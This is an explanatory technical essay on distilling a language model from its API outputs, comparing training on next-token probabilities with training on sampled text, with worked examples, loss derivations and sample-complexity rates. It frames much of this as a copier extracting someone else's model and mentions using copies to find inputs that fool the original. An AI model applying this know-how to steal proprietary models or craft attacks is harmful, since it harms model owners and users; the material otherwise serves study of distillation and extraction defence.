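# Distillation from next-token probabilities versus distillation from sampled text

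## What a language model can reveal to someone who copies it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). When the teacher is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher computes for every possible next word or from text the teacher has written. Developers who distil their own models can use either. People who copy someone else's model usually reach it through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on a company's servers, and they can use only what the API returns.

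OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023) shows the difference between receiving only a model's text and also receiving its probabilities. Its prompt instructs a model to sort a news headline into one of four categories (Technology, Politics, Sports or Art) and to reply with only the category's name. For the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", GPT-4o answers "Art", and an interface that returns only text would give just that word. The guide then requests the two most likely answers and their probabilities from a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, which returns "Art" at 97.23% and "Sports" at 1.39%.

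That leaves 1.38% for everything else the model could have written. Only an interface that returns every option's probability would show how this remainder is divided. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 chooses among roughly 100,000 units of text at each step.

A copier who sees only "Art" can't tell whether its probability was close to 1 or barely higher than the next answer's. Asking again may help if the model picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, because "Sports" should then turn up about once in 72 tries. But the guide's code turns this randomness off, so the model gives its most likely answer every time.

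### Tokens, prefixes and temperature

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the most likely token for a headline about a mayor and public transport was "Politics", and the second was the fragment "Polit", with a probability of about one in nine million.

Carlini and colleagues treat a language model as a function that takes a prefix (the prompt plus any part of the answer already written) and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To compute them, the network first gives each token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each resulting value by the sum of those values, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

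A language model generates text in a loop. The model computes a next-token distribution, software picks a token from it and adds that token to the prefix, and the model runs again. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of France is", which a model might continue with "Paris" and then a full stop. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) lists the common ways to pick a token. Random sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them.

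Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. The softmax divides every logit z by a number T before exponentiating:

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and in the tennis example "Art" is about 70 times as likely as "Sports". Raising T to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, a little over 8, while lowering T to 0.5 squares it, to about 4,900. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

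The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This identity is exact. If a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the full stop after it 0.8, the two-token answer would have a probability of 0.72. Products of hundreds of such factors become very small, so software adds their logarithms instead. These logarithms are the "logprobs" in the guide's title. APIs that disclose probabilities have usually given the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens.

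### Where distillation comes from

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but running them all for large numbers of users takes too much computation, so the researchers wanted one small model that would do nearly as well.

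Hinton and colleagues' solution uses the probabilities that a model gives to wrong answers. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The full set of probabilities, called a soft label, therefore carries information about which things resemble which. An ordinary training label, called a hard label, lacks this information because it names only the right class. Since much of the information is in very small numbers, Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both the teacher and the student during training, which makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. They set the student's temperature back to 1 afterwards.

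"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

In a stranger experiment, the student was trained on images that included no 3s. It still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and it got 98.6% of them right after a single number was raised, its built-in bias towards answering "3". The new value was chosen to suit the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat. Still, the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

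A language model makes a choice of this kind at every token, with its vocabulary as the set of classes. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) brought the method to machine translation and named its two main forms. Word-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's next-token distribution at each position in a text. Sequence-level distillation trains the student on whole outputs from the teacher, as ordinary training text. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) gives "soft distillation" and "hard distillation" as synonyms, and Fang and colleagues write "token-level" for "word-level". A copier needs the teacher's probabilities to compute the word-level loss function, but can do sequence-level distillation with the teacher's text alone.

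### Evaluators and generators

Learning theory had separate terms for these two kinds of information long before large language models. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two ways to represent a probability distribution over strings of n bits. An evaluator takes a string and outputs its probability. A generator takes random bits and outputs a string drawn from the distribution. An efficient evaluator or generator must be a circuit whose size is at most polynomial in n.

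A distribution can be easy to sample from even when computing the probability of a given sample is intractable. One example is a circuit that takes random input bits and sets each output bit to 1 if any of at most k inputs is 1, where outputs can share inputs. Running the circuit takes little computation. But Kearns and colleagues prove that once k reaches 3, finding the probability of a given output can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists generally believe to be intractable. They also give an algorithm that, for small k, reconstructs the whole circuit exactly from samples of its output. A learner can therefore have a perfect copy of the source and still be unable to compute how likely a particular output was.

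Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gives the opposite case. As Tewari describes it, anyone can compute the probability of a given string from public information, but producing new strings requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is believed to be infeasible without a secret key. These gaps all come from limits on computing time. Given unlimited time, one could compute the probability of any output by running the generator on every possible string of random bits and counting how often that output appears.

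In the 1994 paper, the learner receives only samples and must produce an evaluator or a generator. For someone copying a language model, the same two terms can describe the input instead. Evaluator access lets the copier obtain the probability that the teacher gives to a text the copier chooses, and generator access lets the copier draw samples from the teacher without their probabilities. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023), a theoretical paper on an older and simpler family of sequence models, makes much the same distinction. Its learner has either an "exact conditional probability oracle", which takes an opening and a continuation and returns the exact probability of the continuation, or a "conditional sampling oracle", which takes an opening and returns a random continuation.

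There is no problem like the OR-gate one for a model that writes token by token, if the copier can submit any prefix and read the full next-token distribution. To find the probability of a 200-token answer, the copier submits the prompt, looks up the probability of the answer's first token, adds that token to the prefix, repeats this for each remaining token, and multiplies the 200 probabilities. To generate an answer instead, they use their own random numbers to draw a token from the distribution that follows the prompt, add it to the prefix, and repeat. Both tasks can use the same 200 queries, and neither requires the teacher's own sampling software.

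Estimating probabilities from samples takes far more work than sampling from known probabilities, because a copier with only samples has to count how often each token appears. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws. Counting is infeasible for whole texts. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the complete answer would appear about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

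### A ladder of access

Real interfaces range from full disclosure to bare text. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) distinguish three levels, each with an OpenAI model as its example. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights, so a copier can read the logits for the entire vocabulary. An early interface to GPT-3 returned the log-probability of each token in the response, and the chat interface to GPT-4, when they wrote, returned only the response. They see a trend of stronger models disclosing less. A finer division has five levels, illustrated here with the tennis headline.

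| Access | What the copier obtains | In the tennis example |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities for any supplied text | The whole next-token distribution after every prefix the copier submits | A probability for every token in the vocabulary, after the prompt or after any partial answer the copier invents |
| Top-k probabilities along the model's own output | The k largest next-token probabilities at each step of an answer the teacher writes | "Art" 97.23%, "Sports" 1.39% |
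| Probability of the emitted token only | One number for each token the teacher writes | "Art" 97.23% |
| Text from a chosen prefix | The teacher's continuation of an answer the copier has begun | Whatever follows "Sports, because" |
| Text from a prompt only | Complete answers, from their first token | "Art" |

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute the probability of every possible next token, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary.

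Top-k probabilities omit the tail of the distribution and cover only text that the teacher generated, so a copier can't use them to find how likely the teacher would be to produce some other sentence, such as one the student wrote. When the interface reports only the emitted token's log-probability, the copier can add up these values to get the exact probability of the teacher's whole answer, but learns nothing about the alternatives at any step. Even that total can be unavailable, because a token outside the 20 most likely gets the placeholder value −9999.0, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library.

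The two lowest levels of access both return only text, but differ in whether the copier can choose how the teacher's answer begins. With that control, the copier can give the teacher the same half-finished sentence a thousand times and count the next tokens to roughly estimate the next-token distribution at any chosen position. They can also have the teacher continue a passage that the student began. If the copier controls only the prompt, sampled answers diverge after a few tokens, and the copier seldom sees the same long prefix twice.

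An actual API may combine features from different rungs. Top-k output combined with a free choice of prefix is awkward for a company trying to withhold its probabilities, because a copier can go through any text one token at a time and get the probability of each token that is among the k most likely at its position. The API then works as an evaluator, except that it gives no probability for the text's other tokens.

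### Performing as well, or behaving the same

How much it matters that the teacher withholds some information depends on what the copy is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two aims. A copy has accuracy if it matches the teacher's performance in some domain, and fidelity if it gives approximately the same output as the teacher on any valid input. Carlini and colleagues apply these terms to language models.

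Accuracy and fidelity, meaning agreement with the teacher, can differ widely. Suppose the teacher and the student each get 90 questions in 100 right. If they miss different questions, they disagree on 20 of the 100, so the student is as accurate as the teacher but a mediocre copy of it. A perfect copy would repeat all ten of the teacher's mistakes, which nobody building a useful product would want. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, a thief who wants the model's commercial value can settle for accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who uses the copy for reconnaissance, for instance to search in private for inputs that will also fool the original.

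They define fidelity more loosely than Carlini and colleagues do, as the share of inputs from a chosen distribution on which the two models pick the same top answer. The strictest realistic goal is functional equivalence, which means the same output on every possible input. Recovering the exact weights from outputs alone is impossible for many networks. In a common type of network, for example, you can multiply the weights entering a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number without changing the network's outputs.

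Hinton and colleagues used distillation to make a model more accurate. In their speech-recognition experiment, the distilled model classified 60.8% of short audio frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten-model ensemble it was distilled from and 58.9% for a model of the same size with ordinary training. These figures don't measure how often the distilled model and the ensemble made the same errors.

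Agreement on the top answer is also a coarse test for a language model. Two students could both rate "Art" highest for the tennis headline, while one gives "Sports" 1.39%, as the teacher does, and the other gives it 40%. Both would answer "Art" with greedy decoding, but with random sampling the second would answer "Sports" two times in five.

Fang and colleagues therefore list measures that compare whole distributions, including the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They treat calibration as separate from accuracy and fidelity. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it assigns a 90% probability are correct. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good calibration, because a student that exactly reproduces an overconfident teacher's probabilities will be just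 as overconfident.

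## The two training objectives and how they are related

Training on a teacher's probabilities and training on its text minimise the same quantity on average, and favour the same student, if the text is sampled from the teacher in the right way. Text alone then gives noisier information about the same target. Common practice often breaks the sampling conditions, which changes the target.

### The two losses

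A loss is a number that measures how badly the student is doing, and training adjusts the student to lower it. Let p stand for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Write hₜ for the prefix just before token t, which is the prompt x followed by y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. In this notation, Kim and Rush define the word-level loss on a text y as

L_word(y) = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | hₜ) log q(v | hₜ)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the outer sum runs over every position in the text, including the end-of-text marker. Each position contributes a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's next-token distribution equals the teacher's. The text y affects the loss only by supplying the prefixes.

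The sequence-level loss is a cross-entropy over whole texts:

L_seq = − Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)

This sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. But L_seq is also the average of −log q(y | x) over texts the teacher generates, so a copier can estimate it by sampling texts from the teacher and averaging. By the chain rule, −log q(y | x) is the sum of −log q(yₜ | hₜ) over the positions in the text, which is the ordinary loss for training a language model on text, with each token as a hard label.

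The two losses are equal on average if the prefixes come from text the teacher generated. They differ in Kim and Rush's experiments, where the word-level loss took its prefixes from human translations. Kim and Rush call the losses "inherently different" because one of them sums over exponentially many texts.

### Why the losses agree

Suppose the teacher samples a text y, drawing each token with exactly the probability it computes. Then

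E[ −log q(y | x) ] = E[ L_word(y) ]

where E is the average over the teacher's texts. The left side is the expected loss with hard labels, and the right side is the expected loss with soft labels at the same prefixes.

The proof splits −log q(y | x) into one term per position, −log q(yₜ | hₜ). Expectation is linear, so we can treat each position separately. For a fixed prefix hₜ, the teacher draws yₜ from p(· | hₜ), so the average of −log q(yₜ | hₜ) is −Σᵥ p(v | hₜ) log q(v | hₜ), which is the word-level term for that position. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the right side.

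A toy teacher makes this concrete. It answers "Yes" or "No", adds a full stop or an exclamation mark, and ends.

| Prefix after the prompt | How often the teacher reaches it | Teacher's next token | Student's next token | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | "Yes" 0.8, "No" 0.2 | "Yes" 0.6, "No" 0.4 | 0.592 |
| "Yes" | 0.8 | "." 0.9, "!" 0.1 | "." 0.7, "!" 0.3 | 0.441 |
| "No" | 0.2 | "." 0.5, "!" 0.5 | "." 0.5, "!" 0.5 | 0.693 |

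Multiplying each cross-entropy by how often the teacher reaches the prefix, then adding the results, gives 0.592 + 0.353 + 0.139 = 1.084 (in natural logarithms). For whole texts, let p and q be the probabilities that the teacher and student give an answer, such as 0.72 and 0.42 for "Yes." Adding up −p log q over the four answers also gives 1.084.

The equality holds for every student, including one too small to match its teacher, so with unlimited data both methods would rank all students in the same order. The cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, is a KL divergence.

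Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state the result in that form, which they take from earlier work by Malagutti and colleagues:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_h p(h) · KL( p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h) )

Here p(h) is the probability that the teacher's text begins with h. The theorem requires both models to use the same tokens and to eventually end their texts with probability one. It also requires the cross-entropy between them to be finite, which rules out a student that gives zero probability to any text the teacher can write.

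### The noise in a single sampled token

At each prefix, a copier with the teacher's probabilities has the whole vector p, and a copier with sampled text has one draw from it. The cost of having only one draw shows up in the gradient, which tells the training software how to change the student's logits. Since q comes from a softmax, −log q(y) equals log Σⱼ exp(z(j)) − z(y). Differentiating this gives

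- with a soft label: q − p
- with a hard label: q − e(y)

where e(y) is the one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token the teacher wrote and a 0 for every other token.

If a teacher assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to three possible next tokens and a student assigns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the soft-label gradient with respect to the student's logits is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The hard-label gradient depends on which token the teacher samples. It is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the first token, (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) for the second and (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) for the third. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, these three gradients average to the soft-label gradient, although none of them equals it.

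The difference between the two gradients is p − e(y), whatever the student's probabilities are. Its expected squared length is the variance that sampling adds:

Σᵥ p(v)(1 − p(v)) = 1 − Σᵥ p(v)²

This is also the chance that two independent draws from the teacher differ. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. The squared length of the soft-label gradient in the example is 0.06, so one draw contains almost eight times as much noise as signal. Averaging over 100 draws at the same prefix would reduce the noise to 0.0046.

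For a teacher that is nearly certain, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the added variance is about 0.04. Sampling picks the most likely token 98% of the time, so the hard label is usually almost the same as the soft one. Training on probabilities therefore removes little noise where the next token is nearly determined, such as at the end of a long word, and much more where several continuations are plausible.

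This measure gives little weight to rare tokens. If the teacher's probabilities were (0.98, 0.019, 0.001), the variance would barely change, from 0.0394 to 0.0392. But a copier might need several hundred draws at that prefix to notice that one of the rare tokens was 19 times as likely as the other, and could read it at once from the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise the digit 3 from small probabilities like these. (How the number of samples needed grows with the vocabulary is a question for learning theory.)

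*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses how the noise affects a whole training run by comparing classifiers trained on exact class probabilities with classifiers trained on one-hot labels drawn from those probabilities. Once q equals p, the soft-label gradient is zero for every example, so the student stops changing. Hard labels keep changing the student, so with a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) it fluctuates around the optimum without settling. In the paper's simulation, both kinds of student approached the lowest loss at the same speed, but only the one trained on exact probabilities settled there.

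Their proof assumes that the student can reproduce the probabilities exactly, which a small student of a large language model usually can't. Their experiments on real data used image classifiers. They also find that when the labels contain some error, the hovering returns in proportion to the variance of the error. A copier who estimates p by counting repeated samples has a similar problem, because extra samples reduce the noise but don't remove it.

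### Noise over whole texts

Soft labels remove the randomness in the choice of token at a given prefix, but not the randomness in which prefixes the sampled texts contain.

Rao-Blackwellization is a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average, given what is already known. At a single fixed prefix, it can't increase the variance. Amini and colleagues used it to estimate the KL divergence between two language models, p and q. The plain method averages log(p(y)/q(y)) over texts y sampled from p. Their method samples the same texts, but computes the exact KL divergence between the next-token distributions at each prefix and adds these up. Both methods are right on average, but only the plain estimate can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

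Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11, around a mean of 6.76.

They also stated as a theorem that their method's variance is never higher than the plain method's. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that this is wrong in general. The guarantee applies to each position separately, but in a whole text the differences at one position can cancel those at another, and averaging at each position removes this cancellation.

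Consider a two-token example in which the teacher writes A or B with probability 1/2 each, and then always writes c. The student gives A a probability of 1/4 and B a probability of 3/4, then gives c a probability of 1 after A and 1/3 after B. Ac and Bc each have a probability of 1/2 under the teacher and 1/4 under the student, so the plain method returns log 2, or 0.693, for either text. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.144 if the sampled text begins with A and 1.242 if it begins with B.

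Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues compared the methods on 4,096 prompts, and the plain method had the lower variance on 1.5% of them. Rao-Blackwellization reduced the overall variance for all eight pairs of models they tried. The benefit was greatest when the two models were similar. The variance fell to between 6% and 11% of its former level for successive versions of one Gemma model, but only to 86% for a pair of GPT-2 models.

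Amini and colleagues also prove a theorem about gradients, but it assumes that the student generates the text. In ordinary sequence-level distillation the teacher generates it, so the theorem doesn't apply. The result for a fixed prefix does hold for distillation, but lower variance over whole texts is likely, not certain.

### Prefixes from someone else's text

The identity averages over prefixes from the teacher's own texts. Instead of generating texts with the teacher, a developer who has its weights can run it over an existing corpus and record its next-token distribution at each position, but this changes how much each prefix counts in the average.

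Suppose 60% of the answers in a corpus begin with "No", though the toy teacher begins only 20% of its answers that way. The weights on the last two rows of the table then change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6. This doesn't hurt a student that can match the teacher everywhere, but a smaller student that can't will match it more closely after "No" and less closely after "Yes", even though the teacher generates "Yes" far more often.

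The effect on performance may be modest. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) show in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that, because each component of q − p lies between −1 and 1, a small change in the mix of prefixes can only change the gradient by a proportionate amount. They also trained students with about a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, using text that ranged from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. With this loss, the students' accuracy stayed above 80% across that range, and at the lower of two learning rates it varied by only 5.2 percentage points. However, the experiment covered only one task and did not measure fidelity.

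When the student trains on text the teacher didn't write, each hard label is a token chosen by the text's writer, so it no longer estimates the teacher's probabilities. In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. Their loss combines the corpus's own next tokens with soft labels from a weaker teacher of 1.5 billion parameters. According to their analysis, relying more on the teacher reduces variance but adds bias, because the student also learns the teacher's errors.

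Rawat and colleagues therefore used the teacher only early in training. The student outperformed a conventionally trained model of the same size on a wide range of benchmarks, with less than 70% as many training steps. If they had wanted a faithful copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, they would have had no reason to stop using it, because a faithful copy also reproduces the teacher's errors.

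Someone without access to the teacher's probabilities can still train a student on an existing corpus if the API lets them choose the prefix. They submit each prefix from the corpus and keep one sampled token as the training target, which gives a hard-label estimate of the same word-level loss. But this takes one query per position, whereas ordinary sampling produces a whole text from one request.

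### How the decoding method changes the target

The proof also assumes that the teacher samples tokens with exactly the probabilities in p. Any other decoding method produces text from a different distribution, and a student trained on that text learns that distribution instead. For a teacher with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the targets are as follows:

| How the teacher picks its token | First token | Second token | Third token |
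|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Random sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last three rows, the student becomes more confident than its teacher and gives less varied answers. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the student closer to the wrong target.

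A copier who knows the temperature can undo its effect. If a student has learned the second row perfectly, sampling from it at temperature 2 will reproduce the first. The copier can't reverse top-k sampling or greedy decoding this way, because the text doesn't show the ratios between the probabilities of the tokens these methods exclude. The training loss also keeps pushing the student's probability for an excluded token towards zero.

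Word-level distillation has the same problem if the developer changes only the teacher's temperature. Rawat and colleagues describe this as a common strategy, in which the developer raises each of the teacher's probabilities to a power, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the result as the soft label. Hinton and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training the student at the same temperature.

Kim and Rush's sequence-level method replaces the teacher's whole distribution over texts with its mode, the single most probable text. Finding the mode is infeasible, so they approximate it with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable. On average, the output they trained on accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in German–English translation and 2.3% in Thai–English. Keeping the five best outputs raised these figures to 2.8% and 3.8%.

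Kim and Rush concede that the mode "seems like a poor approximation" and mention random sampling as an alternative, but they found that the mode worked well in practice. A translator needs only one good translation, so concentrating on a single output may do no harm and may even help. But training on the mode doesn't show the student how the teacher divides the other 97% or more of its probability, so the student's probabilities shouldn't be taken as estimates of the teacher's.

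### Forward and reverse KL

All the losses so far correspond to the forward KL divergence, which weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL weights it by the student's:

- forward: Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v)/q(v) )
- reverse: Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v)/p(v) )

The two objectives rank imperfect students differently, which matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one, and the student can represent only two approximations of this distribution.

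| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrates on one good token: (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the first student, which covers both good continuations but writes the bad one a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the second, which rarely writes the bad one but gives very little probability to one of the good ones. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off. Forward KL can lead a small student to write things its teacher gives low probability, including false statements. Reverse KL can avoid this, but the answers are less varied. In the paper's experiments, the better choice depended on the task.

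The gradients differ too. Piskorz and colleagues show that the reverse-KL gradient for a token's logit is q(v)·[log(q(v)/p(v)) − KL], where q is the student's distribution, p is the teacher's, and KL is the reverse divergence at that prefix. If the student assigns a token almost no probability, the gradient is close to zero even when the teacher assigns it high probability, so the student may never recover the token. If the student assigns substantial probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, the logarithm can become arbitrarily large and destabilise training.

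When computed over whole texts, forward KL is an average over texts the teacher writes, while reverse KL is an average over texts the student writes. A copier can therefore estimate the forward-KL gradient from the teacher's samples without knowing the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's texts (evaluator access). A copier using an API that returns only text cannot compute reverse KL directly, however many samples it collects.

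Student-written text also complicates the gradient, because changing the student changes which prefixes appear. Token-by-token losses usually treat the sampled text as fixed. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that this simplification makes no difference when the teacher writes the text. When the student writes it, the token-by-token gradient is only part of the gradient for whole texts.

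*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that sampling a text from the student and differentiating log(q(y)/p(y)) as if the text were fixed produces a gradient that averages zero, so the student gets no consistent direction in which to improve. The same formula does give the right value for the divergence itself.

It is less clear that a full correction is worthwhile. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that an estimator based on single sampled tokens had higher variance and controlled the divergence less well. But Amini and colleagues' Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which also accounts for the effect on later prefixes, was more complex and brought no measurable gain. In distillation, reverse KL is used mainly in methods that train on the student's own text.

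### When teacher and student use different tokens

Any loss that compares p(v | h) with q(v | h) requires token v to be in both vocabularies and both models to have reached the same point in the text. If the teacher writes "Politics" as one token and the student writes it as "Polit" and "ics", the student has no probability for the token "Politics" to compare with the teacher's. Piskorz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each teacher and student from the same model family.

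Distillation from sampled text does not require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. The student's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the teacher's text in its own way, and the student trains on the resulting tokens as ordinary hard labels. This gives text a practical advantage over probabilities when the two models' vocabularies differ.

When the teacher and student use different tokenizers, a developer can still compare their probabilities over spans of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both. If the student splits "Politics" into "Polit" and "ics", the developer can multiply its probabilities for the two tokens and compare the result with the teacher's probability for the whole word. This works for the words that appear in the text, but it gives only one number per span and leaves out the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

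Even that number is approximate, because a model can often produce the same word from more than one sequence of tokens, and the word's exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. In OpenAI's headline example the error would be tiny, since the model was extremely unlikely to begin the word with "Polit".

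## Theory: how much can be learned from each kind of answer

A copier who trains on sampled text gets one draw from each next-token distribution, and learning that distribution takes more draws when the vocabulary is larger. Zhao and Zhu calculated how many draws are needed in a model where a teacher assigns probabilities to A possible labels in each of S contexts. For a language model, the labels are tokens and the contexts are prefixes. The student estimates the teacher's probabilities from n samples, each consisting of a random context and a label that the teacher drew for it.

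They measure the student's error by total variation distance, which for a single context is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distance is 0.2. The overall error is the average distance over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

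How fast the error falls depends on what the teacher discloses with each sampled token:

| What the student learns besides the token | Error, ignoring constants | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hard label) | √(SA/n) | Chance variation in the counts |
| The probability of that token | SA/n | Tokens the student never saw |
| The whole next-token distribution (soft label) | S/n | Contexts the student never saw |

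These are worst-case rates. For any method the student uses, there is some teacher for which the student's error is at least this large, up to a constant factor. For each row, Zhao and Zhu also give a simple method that achieves the rate.

### Where the rates come from

With hard labels, the student can do no better than estimate each token's probability from how often it appears. In m samples from one context, the observed frequency of a token with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Half the sum of these deviations over all A tokens is at most ½√(A/m), and it is largest when the teacher assigns all tokens about the same probability. If the S contexts are equally common, each gets about n/S of the n samples, so the error is about ½√(SA/n).

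To show that no method can beat this rate, Zhao and Zhu group the tokens into pairs and make one token in each pair slightly more likely than the other. If the gap is small enough, n samples are too few to tell which token is more likely, so any student will get the order wrong in many of the pairs.

When each sampled token comes with its probability, the student needs to see a token only once, so all the error comes from tokens that haven't appeared. A token with probability p is missing from m draws with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the missing probability. This is at most about 0.37/m. Summing over A tokens and setting m = n/S gives an error bound proportional to SA/n. The error is largest when the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens that each have a probability of about 1/m.

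With soft labels, a single visit to a context gives the student all of the teacher's next-token probabilities for it. The same calculation then applies to contexts instead of tokens and gives S/n, which doesn't depend on the vocabulary size.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the differences are enormous. Ignoring constants, these are the samples needed per context:

| Target error | Hard labels | Probability of the sampled token | Soft labels |
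|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 |

At an error of 0.1, learning the sampled token's probability reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10, and learning the rest of the distribution reduces it by another factor of 100,000. Zhao and Zhu don't analyse top-k probabilities, but a student that matches the k disclosed probabilities at a context can be wrong there only about how the remaining probability is divided. Its error at that context is therefore at most the remaining probability. For the tennis headline, matching the probabilities of the top two answers would leave an error of at most 0.0138.

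Few real teachers are as hard to learn from as the worst case. The teachers that make the last two rates tight change with n, so that some tokens or contexts are always just rare enough to miss. For a fixed teacher whose tokens and contexts all have some minimum probability, the error of a student trained on probabilities eventually falls exponentially, because the student has soon seen every token and context. Zhao and Zhu confirmed this in a simulation with 100 contexts and 25 labels.

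Hard labels also do better when the teacher is nearly certain of its answers. Let ξ be twice the probability that the teacher gives to everything except its most likely token, in the context where it is least certain. The average error from counting is then at most about

√(ξSA/n) + S/n

If the top token has a probability of 99% in every context, ξ is 0.02, and the first term reaches a given size with only a fiftieth as many samples. If ξ is as small as 1/n, the whole error falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does with soft labels.

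Since ξ depends on the least certain context, a single prefix with many plausible continuations can make this bound weak. But an earlier line in the proof uses an average over contexts, which the final formula replaces with the maximum. A teacher that is nearly certain at most positions and uncertain at a few should therefore take much less text to copy than the worst case suggests.

### A loss that learns the wrong distribution

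When an API reports only the emitted token's probability, an obvious way to use this number is to multiply the usual hard-label loss by it:

− Σᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ) log q(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the token the teacher drew in context sᵢ. The formula looks like the soft-label cross-entropy with some terms missing, but Zhao and Zhu prove that it trains the student towards the wrong target. Likely tokens already appear more often in the sample, in proportion to their probability. Multiplying by the probability counts it a second time, so the student converges to the teacher's distribution squared and rescaled to sum to one:

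q(v) = p(v)² / Σᵤ p(u)²

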